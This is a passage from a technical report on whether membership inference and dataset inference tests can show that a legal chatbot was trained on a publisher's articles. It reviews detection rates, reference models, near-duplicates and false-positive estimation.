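The publisher should be wary of this method because it relies on a batch with many non-members. If the company used all 1,000 articles and the publisher tests only those, the reference model trains only on members, and the gap that the test measures shrinks. The publisher would have to mix in articles that the company cannot have used. Even then, each article's score would depend partly on which other articles were in the batch.

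The table gives averages for each test. The last column shows what the plain reference ratio caught in the same experiments, with the base model as its reference.

| Test | Suspect models | Texts | Epochs | Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Reference ratio's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPV-MIA | GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B, LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia, two news sets | 10 | Base model fine-tuned on the suspect's output | 0.92 | 47% | 10% |
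| DF-MIA | GPT-Neo-1.3B, OPT-2.7B, LLaMA-3-8B | Wikipedia, two news sets | Not in the main paper | Base model fine-tuned on the tested texts | 0.87 | 13% | 4% |
| WBC | Pythia-2.8B | Eleven collections | 3 | Base model | 0.84 | 13% | 4% |
| EZ-MIA | GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B | Wikipedia, two news sets | 3 | Base model | 0.90 | 37% | 5% |
| LT-MIA | Seven transformers of up to 7 billion weights | Wikipedia, two news sets, code | 3 | Base model | 0.91 | 38% | 6% |

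### The same test can give very different results

The rows of the table can't be compared directly, because the experiments differ. SPV-MIA, for example, is listed at 47%, but the EZ-MIA paper reports that SPV-MIA's official code caught 14% on models fine-tuned for three epochs. Chen and colleagues got 6% from SPV-MIA on their eleven collections. Fewer epochs probably explain a good part of the drop. Researchers introducing a new test also have little reason to get the best results from an older one.

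EZ-MIA's results vary about as much. After three epochs of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA caught 66.3% of members at a 1% FPR in its first paper but 5.8% in the LT-MIA paper. The two papers share three authors. The main difference they report for this case is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and was half as high in the later paper. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.984 and 0.971. With WBC, Chen and colleagues found no usable signal in GPT-2 on the Khan Academy texts (AUC 0.505).

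An expert who applied a detection rate from any of these papers to the legal chatbot would be guessing, and the AUC would do little to show whether the guess was wrong.

### What makes fine-tuning easier to detect

The test catches more of the fine-tuning texts when the model trains on them for more epochs. In one EZ-MIA experiment on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the test caught 54% of members after one epoch and 90% after three. The gap between the model's loss on its training texts and on other texts also grew with each epoch. A company that stops training before this gap gets large will leave weaker evidence, and it has a good commercial reason to stop, because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new questions.

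A larger fine-tuning set makes each text harder to detect. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 Wikipedia passages, and EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.797 to 0.724. The reference ratio's AUC fell from 0.684 to 0.595. If the company mixed the publisher's 1,000 articles into millions of pages of case law, each article would presumably be even harder to detect.

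LoRA makes a bigger difference than either of these in the EZ-MIA experiments. The table shows the share of members caught at a 1% FPR after three epochs on the same news stories.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on the Khan Academy texts. WBC caught 14.6% of members after full fine-tuning, 7.4% after LoRA with rank 64 and 1.8% after LoRA with rank 8. The rank sets the size of the small matrices that LoRA adds. However, the LoRA models also predicted the subject matter less well, so WBC may have caught fewer members partly because those models had learned less. Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After ten epochs, SPV-MIA still had an AUC of 0.951 on Wikipedia text with LoRA, and 0.914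 with another method that adjusted only 0.6 million weights. A company that uses LoRA and trains its chatbot until it works well may therefore leave more of a trace than the table suggests.

Membership inference usually works better on larger fine-tuned models. When Chen and colleagues tested WBC on Pythia models, its AUC rose from about 0.51 at 160 million weights to 0.835 at 2.8 billion. At a 1% FPR, WBC caught 47% of members in Llama-3.2-3B and 57% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Most experiments in this field use models of 14 billion weights or fewer, and a commercial chatbot may have many more.

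The type of text matters at least as much as the model. LT-MIA caught 81% of news stories in a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 but only 13% of Wikipedia passages. Ilić and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 had already trained on Wikipedia, so fine-tuning changed its predictions on those passages less. If so, the test is more likely to catch the publisher's paywalled articles than free ones that any web crawler could have collected. Office emails were harder still, with EZ-MIA catching less than 4% of them in each of the four models it was tried on.

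The test also catches fewer texts when they are short. When Chen and colleagues cut their texts from 512 tokens to 64, the share of fine-tuning texts that WBC caught fell from 13.5% to 1.9%. When texts vary in length, EZ-MIA tends to wrongly flag short ones. In one analysis, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members in general. The publisher should therefore leave its court notices and news briefs out of the exhibit.

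The company could also have tried to hide the trace. Differentially private training adds random noise to each training step to limit what the model can learn from any single text. With the strictest setting Chen and colleagues tried, WBC caught 1.9% of members, but the model also became noticeably worse at predicting text. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), which proposes another test based on tokens the model has low confidence in, also treats such training as an effective defence. Rewording the texts before training can also defeat the tests, and it harms the model much less.

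### Pretraining is much harder

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether tests fail on pretrained models because researchers lack the compute to train enough reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web text, and ran LiRA on them with 128 reference models per test. Their paper, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, is also titled *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

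LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained for one epoch on the usual amount of text for their size. The best result was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model scored 0.553. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much. Training for more epochs did help. The AUC for a 44-million-weight model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it was trained on half as much text for two epochs.

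The largest model tested had 1 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The results rose and fell as model size increased, so they are a weak basis for extrapolating to larger models. They are consistent with the results of Banaei and colleagues, who caught 3.8% of documents in OLMo 2 1B after a single exposure.

Pretraining is probably hard to test because each text in C4 is only one of millions that shape the same weights. A single pass over the data doesn't explain the difficulty, since EZ-MIA caught 54% of members after one epoch of fine-tuning. A company that does "continued pre-training" on billions of tokens of legal text is probably closer to Hayes and colleagues' setting than to the fine-tuning experiments, even though it starts from someone else's finished model.

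### Code

Much of the code published online carries a licence, so programmers have an interest in these tests. In *AST-PAC*, Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect Java files in the original training data of four models with 3 to 7 billion weights, so their results belong with the pretraining ones. They compared each file's score with the scores of altered copies of the same file, and used no reference model.

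The researchers started from PAC, an existing test that makes altered copies of a text by swapping tokens at random. This works tolerably on prose but breaks the syntax of a program, and a code model assigns broken code a low probability whether or not it trained on the original. AST-PAC swaps matching parts of the program, such as one variable declaration for another, so that the copy still parses. Across the four models, PAC's AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, while plain loss ranged from 0.57 to 0.64. AST-PAC did better than PAC on large, complicated files and worse on files full of comments and names. The researchers call these results preliminary and do not report how many files the tests catch at a low false-positive rate, which a claimant would need.

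PAC flagged near-duplicates of training files almost as readily as the files themselves. Koohestani and colleagues consider this useful to auditors, since light editing does not hide the use of a file. In a licence dispute it is also a weakness, because programmers constantly copy and adapt each other's files, and the model may have trained on someone else's version under a more permissive licence.

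Fine-tuned code models are easier to test. EZ-MIA caught 39% of Python files at a 1% false positive rate in Stable-Code-3B, which had been fine-tuned with LoRA for three epochs. LT-MIA caught 5% to 26% in its seven transformers, although it was trained only on ordinary prose.

### How close is the laboratory to the publisher's case?

The researchers had some advantages that the publisher lacks. They split one dataset in two and fine-tuned on one half, so they always had thousands of non-members from the same source. The publisher could most obviously substitute articles it published after the chatbot's release, but those cover later events.

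They also had every token probability. WBC needs the probability of each token in the article, EZ-MIA also needs to know whether each token was the model's top prediction, and LT-MIA needs the model's scores for its entire vocabulary at every position. The publisher would probably need the weights, or a court order, to get all of this data.

The researchers also knew the base model. When Chen and colleagues gave WBC the wrong reference model for Pythia-2.8B, the share of Khan Academy fine-tuning texts it caught fell from 14.6% to 7.7% with a smaller Pythia model and to 4.4% with GPT-J. The publisher may learn the base model's name from the company's marketing or the chatbot's licence notices. If it can't, it should expect to lose much of the signal.

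Not knowing the fine-tuning recipe is the hardest problem to make up for, because the detection rate depends so heavily on it. Once the base model is known, the publisher's expert can fine-tune copies of it on half of the publisher's articles, as for LiRA, using several recipes that the company might plausibly have followed, and count how many articles the test catches with each. If it catches 40% under all of them, then a chatbot that shows no sign of the articles probably never trained on them. If it catches 2% under some, a negative result is almost no evidence either way.

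## Is it easier to prove use of a whole collection than of one document?

Proving use of a whole collection is much easier, provided the claimant has suitable texts to compare with its own. The clearest evidence comes from the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which the reference ratio detected only 3.8% of documents that the model had trained on once. The same scores could usually identify a collection used in training from 13 documents and 13 well-matched comparison texts. With badly matched comparison texts, they almost always wrongly flagged a collection that the model had never trained on.

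### An official training run, repeated with coin flips

The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 2 1B's training data, its code and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat a whole stage of its training, 50 billion tokens long, and change only the documents they wanted to test. The institute's own run of that stage served as the counterfactual model. The experiment had five steps:

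1. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model beforehand.
2. They searched OLMo's earlier training data for the documents that were supposed to be new to the model, and replaced 156 candidates that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it.
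3. They flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair would go into training.
4. They swapped the chosen documents for 0.135% of the tokens in the official data and left everything else in its original order.
5. They computed the reference ratio of both documents in each pair, using the official run as the reference.

Because the members were chosen at random, differences in topic or style cannot explain why they gained more than their partners on average. However, the experiment covers only one small model, and each inserted document began at the start of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect.

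### One document at a time

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. On average, the inserted document gained 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. It gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. Training on a document once therefore has a measurable effect, but the effect is small compared with the variation between documents, since the gap between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than its average. The reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767.

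Banaei and colleagues also tried a standardized ratio. It divides the mean of the token differences δ_t by the standard error of that mean:

standardized ratio = mean(δ_t) / (s / √T_eff),

where s is the standard deviation of δ_t within the document and T_eff is the number of tokens, reduced because neighbouring tokens tend to move together. A small, steady gain over thousands of tokens therefore counts for more than the same average gain in a short post. This raised the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8%, while the AUC hardly changed.

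Scoring more text from a single document helps only up to a point. For arXiv papers, scoring the first 4,096 tokens instead of the first 16 raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.726, but scoring the rest of each paper added only 0.003. Beyond 4,096 tokens, most of the uncertainty came from differences between papers, which more text from the same paper cannot reduce.

Setting a separate threshold for each type of text helped more. Documents the model never trained on also became more probable, and arXiv papers gained the most. A single threshold must therefore be high enough to exclude unused arXiv papers, and most StackExchange posts that the model trained on fall below it. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio caught 16.5% of members overall and the standardized ratio caught 31.4%. The table gives the plain ratio's results by source, with gains in nats per token.

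| Source | Gain of documents never used | Extra gain from training on the document once | Caught at 1% FPR, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.042 | 0.023 | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.011 | 0.018 | 8.5% to 12.7% |
| StackExchange posts | 0.007 | 0.025 | 52.0% |

Short, formulaic posts were the easiest to detect, so there may be an exception to the earlier advice to leave court notices and news briefs out of the exhibit. If the publisher has plenty of similar notices that the company cannot have used, it could include its disputed notices and compare them with those. Otherwise, it should still leave the disputed notices out.

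How much separate thresholds help also depends on the quality of the reference. When the reference was the published checkpoint from just before the repeated stage, the plain ratio detected only 2.8% of members even with separate thresholds.

Repetition makes a single document far easier to identify. The average effect on arXiv papers grew in proportion to the number of times the model saw them, up to 32. The share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition, and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold. This effect could help a publisher whose stories appear on many websites.

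But even with 79% detection, a flag is not reliable evidence that a document was a member when members are rare. At eight exposures, precision was 81% if 5% of the candidates were members and 13% if 0.2% were. Banaei and colleagues also asked how many documents an expert could name as members while aiming to keep false names to about 5% of the list. When documents had one exposure and half of the candidates were members, an expert using the plain ratio could name none. With the standardized ratio, the expert could name about 54 of the 4,832 members, along with three non-members.

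### Why thirteen pairs are enough

A collection is easier because random differences between documents cancel out when the tester averages them. The average gap between members and their partners was 0.71 standard deviations. The number of pairs the tester needs is approximately

n = ((z_α + z_β) / 0.71)².

Here z_α depends on the false-positive rate the tester will accept, and z_β on the power, which is the chance of detecting real use. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so n is 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from their results, the test detected training in 81% of the draws. With the standardized ratio, seven pairs were enough.

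The number depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Documents caught at 1% FPR | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official run, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A run on the same official data in a different random order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

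The publisher's situation would probably match the last row at first, since the chatbot's base model is also the model from before the disputed training. The publisher could match the second row only with the company's recipe and data.

A 5% false-positive rate means that one innocent company in 20 would fail the test, which seems too many for a lawsuit. By the same formula, a test with a 0.1% rate and 95% power needs about 45 pairs with the best reference and about 315 with the published checkpoint. A publisher with 1,000 articles could still supply that many pairs if it could find a partner for each. The official post-training recipe also left most of the average effect in place.

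These counts come from one training run and are not a general standard, since a different training recipe would change the number of pairs. Banaei and colleagues planned only the reference ratio in advance and added the collection tests later as exploratory analyses.

### Training on a subject can look like training on an article

Averaging removes random differences between documents, but not a shift they all share, such as domain spillover. The arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues held out of training gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 that papers gained from training on the paper itself. About 90% of the inserted tokens were from arXiv, so the model had seen many other papers. Differences in hardware and software between the two runs may have caused some of the shift, though the concentration in arXiv suggests that the data mattered more.

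Banaei and colleagues ran a collection test on 13 arXiv papers, using StackExchange posts for comparison. Neither the papers nor the posts had been used in training, but the test classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. The papers gained 0.0355 nats per token more than the posts, a larger difference than training on a paper once produces. Testing more papers would have strengthened the false result.

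A legal publisher suing over a legal chatbot faces the same danger, probably in a worse form. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted documents were a tiny part of the training data, but the chatbot company may have fine-tuned almost entirely on legal text, such as rulings, statutes and articles from publishers that gave permission. If the publisher compared its 1,000 articles with general news, it would very likely get a very small p-value whether or not the company had used any of them.

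The comparison texts therefore have to be legal news that the company could not have obtained, written in the publisher's own style, from the same period and in the same format. For one group of papers, Banaei and colleagues trained on text from the LaTeX source (the typesetting code) but scored each paper's held-back partner using text extracted from a PDF. Scores from the official model, which had trained on neither, already separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. A publisher that compared web pages with files from its editing system could make the same mistake.

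The format of the disputed articles also matters. When the model had trained on the LaTeX text of a paper, the effect measured on the PDF text of that paper was only about a third as large. The publisher should test the version a scraper would have collected, which may not be the cleanest copy in its archive.

News brings a further difficulty because many articles exist in several versions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found 200 news articles with near-duplicates, such as syndicated copies, and fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B on random selections of text. They ran LiRA with reference models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. At a nominal 1% FPR, the test classified 99.7% of articles as members when the model had trained only on another version. Its false positive rate was only 1% to 2% for articles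 without near-duplicates.

Removing duplicates from the training data did not fix this. Liu and colleagues deleted versions when at least 80% of the five-token sequences found in either version appeared in both, then retrained. At a nominal 5% false positive rate, the test still wrongly flagged 92% to 99% of the articles whose near-duplicates fell below that threshold and remained in the data. EZ-MIA, one of the strongest tests that need only the base model, wrongly flagged 63% at the same nominal rate.

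If many of the publisher's articles have near-duplicates, pooling would strengthen misleading evidence against the company. The publisher's collection would look used even if the company had licensed the same court reports from a news agency. The test easily distinguished models trained on a near-duplicate from models that were not (AUC 0.98), but it cannot show whose version was used. The publisher should therefore search the web for near-duplicates of its articles and exclude any that have them. Original interviews and investigations are better evidence.

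### Dataset inference: comparison with unpublished writing

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whole collections, designed with copyright disputes in mind. In its scenario, an author brings an arbiter two sets of texts: published work that the developer may have used, and private work of the same kind that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter needs the suspect model's probabilities but not its weights.

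The procedure uses 52 existing membership scores, including plain loss, the reference ratio and the change in score when someone alters the text slightly. No single score worked well on every kind of text, so the test has to learn which ones to trust:

1. Split the published set and the private set into halves A and B.
2. Compute all 52 scores for each text.
3. Using the A halves, fit a linear model that separates published texts from private ones.
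4. Apply it to the B halves and use a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the published texts look more like training data than the private ones.

Keeping the B halves for the final test prevents quirks of the texts used to fit the linear model from inflating its score. Maini and colleagues repeated the process with ten random splits and combined the p-values.

"LLM Dataset Inference" tested this on Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and kept some texts out of training. For all 20 kinds of text, the test distinguished training texts from held-out ones with a p-value below 0.1, often below 10⁻³⁰. When both sets were held out, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A thousand texts were enough for all 20 kinds, and around 100 were enough for more than half of them.

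These results rest on a nearly ideal comparison, because the developers had drawn both groups from the same source. Maini and colleagues also examined a popular benchmark without such a match, which treated Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as members and later articles as non-members. One test, which averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text, separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7. When they replaced the older articles with other old Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on, the AUC was still 0.7, so the test was detecting the date. Articles published after the chatbot's release are therefore a risky comparison for the publisher's older ones.

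Drafts avoid the problem of dates but raise others. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training on an article also raises the score of a draft that closely resembles it, so the test will tend to miss real use. If editors changed the draft heavily, its rougher style could make the published version look like training data even if the model never trained on it. Articles that the publisher commissioned but never ran might be better, though it would need hundreds of them. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, argue that no comparison set is sound.

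### Comparison with machine-written endings

Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the comparison texts come from a random split of one writer's work. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on some of them. They then ran dataset inference on posts that the model had not trained on, using other unused posts as the comparison. The test should have found no evidence of training, but in all five versions of the experiment it indicated training with a p-value of 0.002 or less.

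Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the different subjects of the posts, which made some sets slightly more predictable than others. Another cause may be that the test treated many snippets from one post as separate pieces of evidence, although they share a subject. The publisher could make the same mistake by cutting 100 articles into 2,000 passages and reporting a p-value as if the passages were independent.

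Their remedy needs no held-back writing. It creates the comparison texts from the disputed ones:

1. Cut the disputed writing into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two groups.
2. Fine-tune a separate language model on the first group so that it learns the writer's style.
3. Give that model the opening of each snippet in the second group and have it write an ending.
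4. Treat the real endings as the suspect set and the machine-written endings as the comparison set.

The real and machine-written endings still differ a little, and one kind might be easier for the suspect model to predict for reasons unrelated to training. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained two classifiers to tell them apart. The first used only the text, while the second also used the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the scores contain information that the text does not, which Zhao and colleagues treat as evidence of training.

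On the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for the others. Zhao and colleagues then tested 16 kinds of text on a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and got the right answer each time at a cut-off of 0.05. They write that every p-value for unused data was above 0.1, but their results table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09, including 0.09 for legal text. At the cut-off of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, the test would have wrongly flagged unused data for four of the 16 kinds of text.

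The method also relies on the first classifier detecting machine-written text well. If it misses a difference that appears in the suspect model's scores, the second classifier will outperform the first even when the model never trained on the articles. Zhao and colleagues guard against one common case, in which machine-written endings are more predictable than real ones, by preventing the second classifier from giving any membership score a negative weight. A company's expert could reasonably ask the publisher to run the whole procedure on a model known not to have trained on the articles.

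### When the chatbot returns only text

Both forms of dataset inference need token probabilities, which the chatbot may not provide. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the chatbot's answers. It needs no held-back texts, but it needs two sets of reference models, one trained on the disputed data and one not.

They fine-tuned copies of five open models from different developers on the disputed dataset of prompts paired with answers. They kept only the prompts for which fine-tuning had moved all five models' answers much closer to the answer in the dataset. They then gave the suspect model each of these prompts three times and checked whether its replies were closer to those of the fine-tuned or the original models. If the replies were closer to those of the fine-tuned models for most of the prompts, they concluded that the suspect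 model had been trained on the dataset.

On four public datasets, the method correctly classified all 160 cases, half of which involved models that had trained on the data. In a harder test, closer to the publisher's situation, Zhou and colleagues split each dataset in half, treated one half as the disputed data and fine-tuned models on the other. The method wrongly flagged five of 100 models, and adding more reference models corrected three of those errors. Detection was also less reliable when the developer had used only part of the data. When the developer had used half, the method missed some models on every dataset, and three out of ten on two of them.

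The publisher might struggle to use this method because a news article has no prompt. It could use the headline or first paragraph as one, but Zhou and colleagues tested only data that already came as prompts and answers. The method also ends in a majority vote, not a p-value, so an expert would have to estimate its error rate by running it on other models, preferably ones fine-tuned on similar legal text without the publisher's articles.

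### Testing for the publisher instead of its articles

The publisher may not know which articles the company took. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, test whether a model was fine-tuned on anything by a given writer, using other texts by the same writer. They compute

T = (1/m) × Σ log [p_suspect(x_i) / p_reference(x_i)], summed over i = 1 to m,

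where x_1 to x_m are the available texts and p is the probability of a whole text. This is the reference ratio again, with totals in place of averages per token, averaged over several documents. The texts can be ones that the model has never seen, so the publisher could use articles that it never released. A high T suggests that the model trained on writing like them. The pretrained base model was generally the best reference, though other models of similar size also worked.

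User inference thus relies on the spillover that the matched pairs in the OLMo experiment were designed to remove. This makes it useful when the training files are unknown, but its results are harder to interpret because training a chatbot on a rival's coverage of the same courts may make the publisher's articles more predictable to it.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on news from half of 2,839 websites, treating each website as a writer. Their test for whether a website's articles were in the data had an AUC of 0.66 and detected 4.3% of the included websites at a 1% false-positive rate. The test did much better on employees' emails, with an AUC of 0.88, probably because names and signatures make each sender easy to recognise and each sender supplied a larger share of the data.

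Pooling articles from the same website raised the AUC on news only from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50, whereas in the OLMo experiment the AUC rose from 0.767 with one document to 0.949 with ten. The gain on news was probably small because each website has peculiarities of subject and style that affect all its articles, so averaging does not remove them. A publisher with a large archive but no matched comparison texts may therefore do little better than it would with a few articles.

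Kandpal and colleagues also showed that, if both models had learned their training data perfectly, the expected value of T would be at most α × χ², where α is the publisher's share of the fine-tuning data and χ² measures how different its writing is from everyone else's. For the same style of writing, halving the publisher's share roughly halves this limit. In a trial with artificial websites whose articles all contained the same ten-token phrase, the AUC was 0.77 when the training data included 100 articles per website, but almost 0.5 when it included five.

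User inference might detect that the company had used the publisher's articles if they made up a large share of the fine-tuning data, especially if they carry a distinctive footer or house style. It could not identify which individual articles the company had used without permission.

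## Can anyone know how often the test accuses wrongly?

Probably nobody can know how often the test wrongly accuses a large commercial model whose training data and recipe are secret. An expert with the company's files could estimate the error rate for a fine-tuned chatbot fairly well by repeating the fine-tuning without the disputed articles. Without those files, the expert can only estimate how often the test would be wrong about similar models.

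### The missing models

Zhang and colleagues make the case against membership inference as proof. A high score should convince a court only if that score would be unlikely had the company not used the article. The probability in question is the false-positive rate in their strict sense, for one fixed article over repeated trainings,

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], over models f trained on D₀,

where x is the disputed article, T is the test's score, S is the set of scores that the tester counts as proof, and D₀ is the company's training data without x. To measure the rate, someone would have to train many models on D₀ and count how many the test flags. For a model like ChatGPT, outsiders know neither D₀ nor the recipe, and training such a model repeatedly would cost far too much even if they knew both.

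Testers therefore usually estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on the one model they have, using many texts that it cannot have trained on. Zhang and colleagues use an invented "bad" model to show how far this estimate can be from the true rate for a particular text x. Suppose that a model trained without x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on randomness in training. Its loss on every other unused text is always 1. The test accuses the company whenever the loss is below 0.5. Running the test on the other texts gives a false-positive rate of zero, however many there are, but the true rate for x is 50%.

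Real models are presumably less erratic, but a milder version of the problem occurs. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that when a tester applies one threshold to all records, the measured false-positive rate is the average of the records' individual rates. In their experiments on tabular data, the individual rates varied widely. A test with a measured rate of 1% might therefore have a rate of 0.1% for half of the publisher's articles and 1.9% for the other half.

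Zhang and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need the missing models. Suppose the publisher had picked x at random from a set of N texts before publishing it, and the choice affected the model only through training on x. If the company did not train on x, the chance that x ranks among the k highest-scoring texts in the set is at most k/N, however unusual the model is. They argue that the comparison texts testers normally use violate at least one of these conditions.

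### Later articles measure the date

Articles published after the developer stopped collecting training data (the model's cutoff) are the easiest comparison texts to find. They were certainly not used in training, but an older article is not a random draw from the same set because of the date effect that Maini and colleagues found.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how the choice of non-members affects five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. When members and non-members came from a random split of the same collection, the tests barely beat guessing, and the reference-based test had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia passages for the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members, that AUC rose to 0.796,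 the highest of the five tests. Subtracting a reference model's score therefore did not correct for the dates. On average, 13.9% of the newer articles' seven-word sequences appeared in the training data, compared with 39.3% for the original non-members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members in eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. They used only the texts, not the model, and beat the best published test on all eight.

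In one of these datasets, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onward. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published test caught 43.2% of the members, looking for the latest date mentioned in each text caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. On a set of arXiv papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This rule caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best published test caught 5.9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

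In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried a similar word-count classifier on six datasets used in more than ten papers. It often had a higher AUC than the membership inference tests. Many of the strong published results on pretrained models therefore probably reflect differences in date and topic. This criticism does not apply to the fine-tuning experiments that split a single collection at random, and Meeus and colleagues recommend such experiments as one remedy.

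The publisher's expert can use this method to check the comparison articles. If a classifier that never sees the chatbot can tell them from the disputed articles, the comparison is unsound. A failure to tell them apart is weaker evidence that the comparison is sound, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Narrower windows and unpublished drafts

Some researchers try to remove the date effect by comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it, but even a month makes some difference. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to one conference. Picking out February papers by a few telltale words identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That was slightly more than the best published test identified, though both did little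 better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues have broader objections to these "debiased" sets, which support conclusions only about texts from just before the cutoff. If a developer copied a news site a year earlier, the tested articles were never in the data even though older ones were. Older articles have also had more time to spread across the web, so the model is more likely to have memorised them. The cutoff is often vague, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may be more recent than the official date. In the publisher's case, the chatbot company may never have announced a cutoff for its fine-tuning data.

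Unpublished drafts are rougher in style, but Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that her first book was as likely to be about Leo Osborne as Harry Potter. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other openly licensed text, with every excerpt from the books removed. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because it has trained on so many pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a second internet, full of pages about Leo Osborne.

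The same thing happens on a smaller scale in legal news. If the publisher broke the news of a judge's resignation, other outlets and law firms' blogs will have repeated the details. A chatbot trained on those pages will assign a higher probability to the published story than to a draft that never appeared. An exclusive is still good evidence if nobody followed it up, but a famous one may be worse evidence than an obscure interview.

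Zhang and colleagues conclude that no test based on ordinary articles can support a reliable accusation against a large production model. They do accept randomly chosen strings planted before publication, watermarks and long verbatim extraction as proof.

### Training the missing models

Their objection depends on nobody being able to repeat the training. They accept that membership inference is sound when the tester controls the training and can run it with and without the disputed text. After disclosure, a tester could come close to these conditions for a fine-tuned chatbot, because fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining and the base model is often public.

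Retraining is useful when a plain search of the disclosed files finds no articles and the publisher suspects that the company removed them first. The company's own account then supplies the null hypothesis, which is that it trained this base model on these files with this recipe. A court-appointed expert could test that account as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the disclosed files n times, with a different random seed each time.
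2. Compute the average log-probability of the publisher's 1,000 articles on each copy, which gives one number per copy.
3. Compute the same number on the chatbot.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the chatbot and calculate p = (count + 1)/(n + 1).

Zhang and colleagues allow x to be a whole collection, so this p-value addresses the probability they ask for. The expert can calculate it without comparison articles because every copy receives the same articles. Unlucky training runs do not invalidate it either, because some of the copies will come from unlucky runs too.

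With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and reaching 0.001 takes 999. If one fine-tune takes six hours on one machine, 99 take about 25 days, or two and a half days on ten machines. This would be affordable in a commercial lawsuit, though long reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning would raise the cost.

The expert needs more than the files:

- the exact version of the base model, which may require its developer's help if the company fine-tuned a closed model through a paid service;
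- the order of the data, the number of epochs, the learning rate, the LoRA settings and the software;
- the details of any later training;
- the disputed version of the chatbot itself, with token probabilities.

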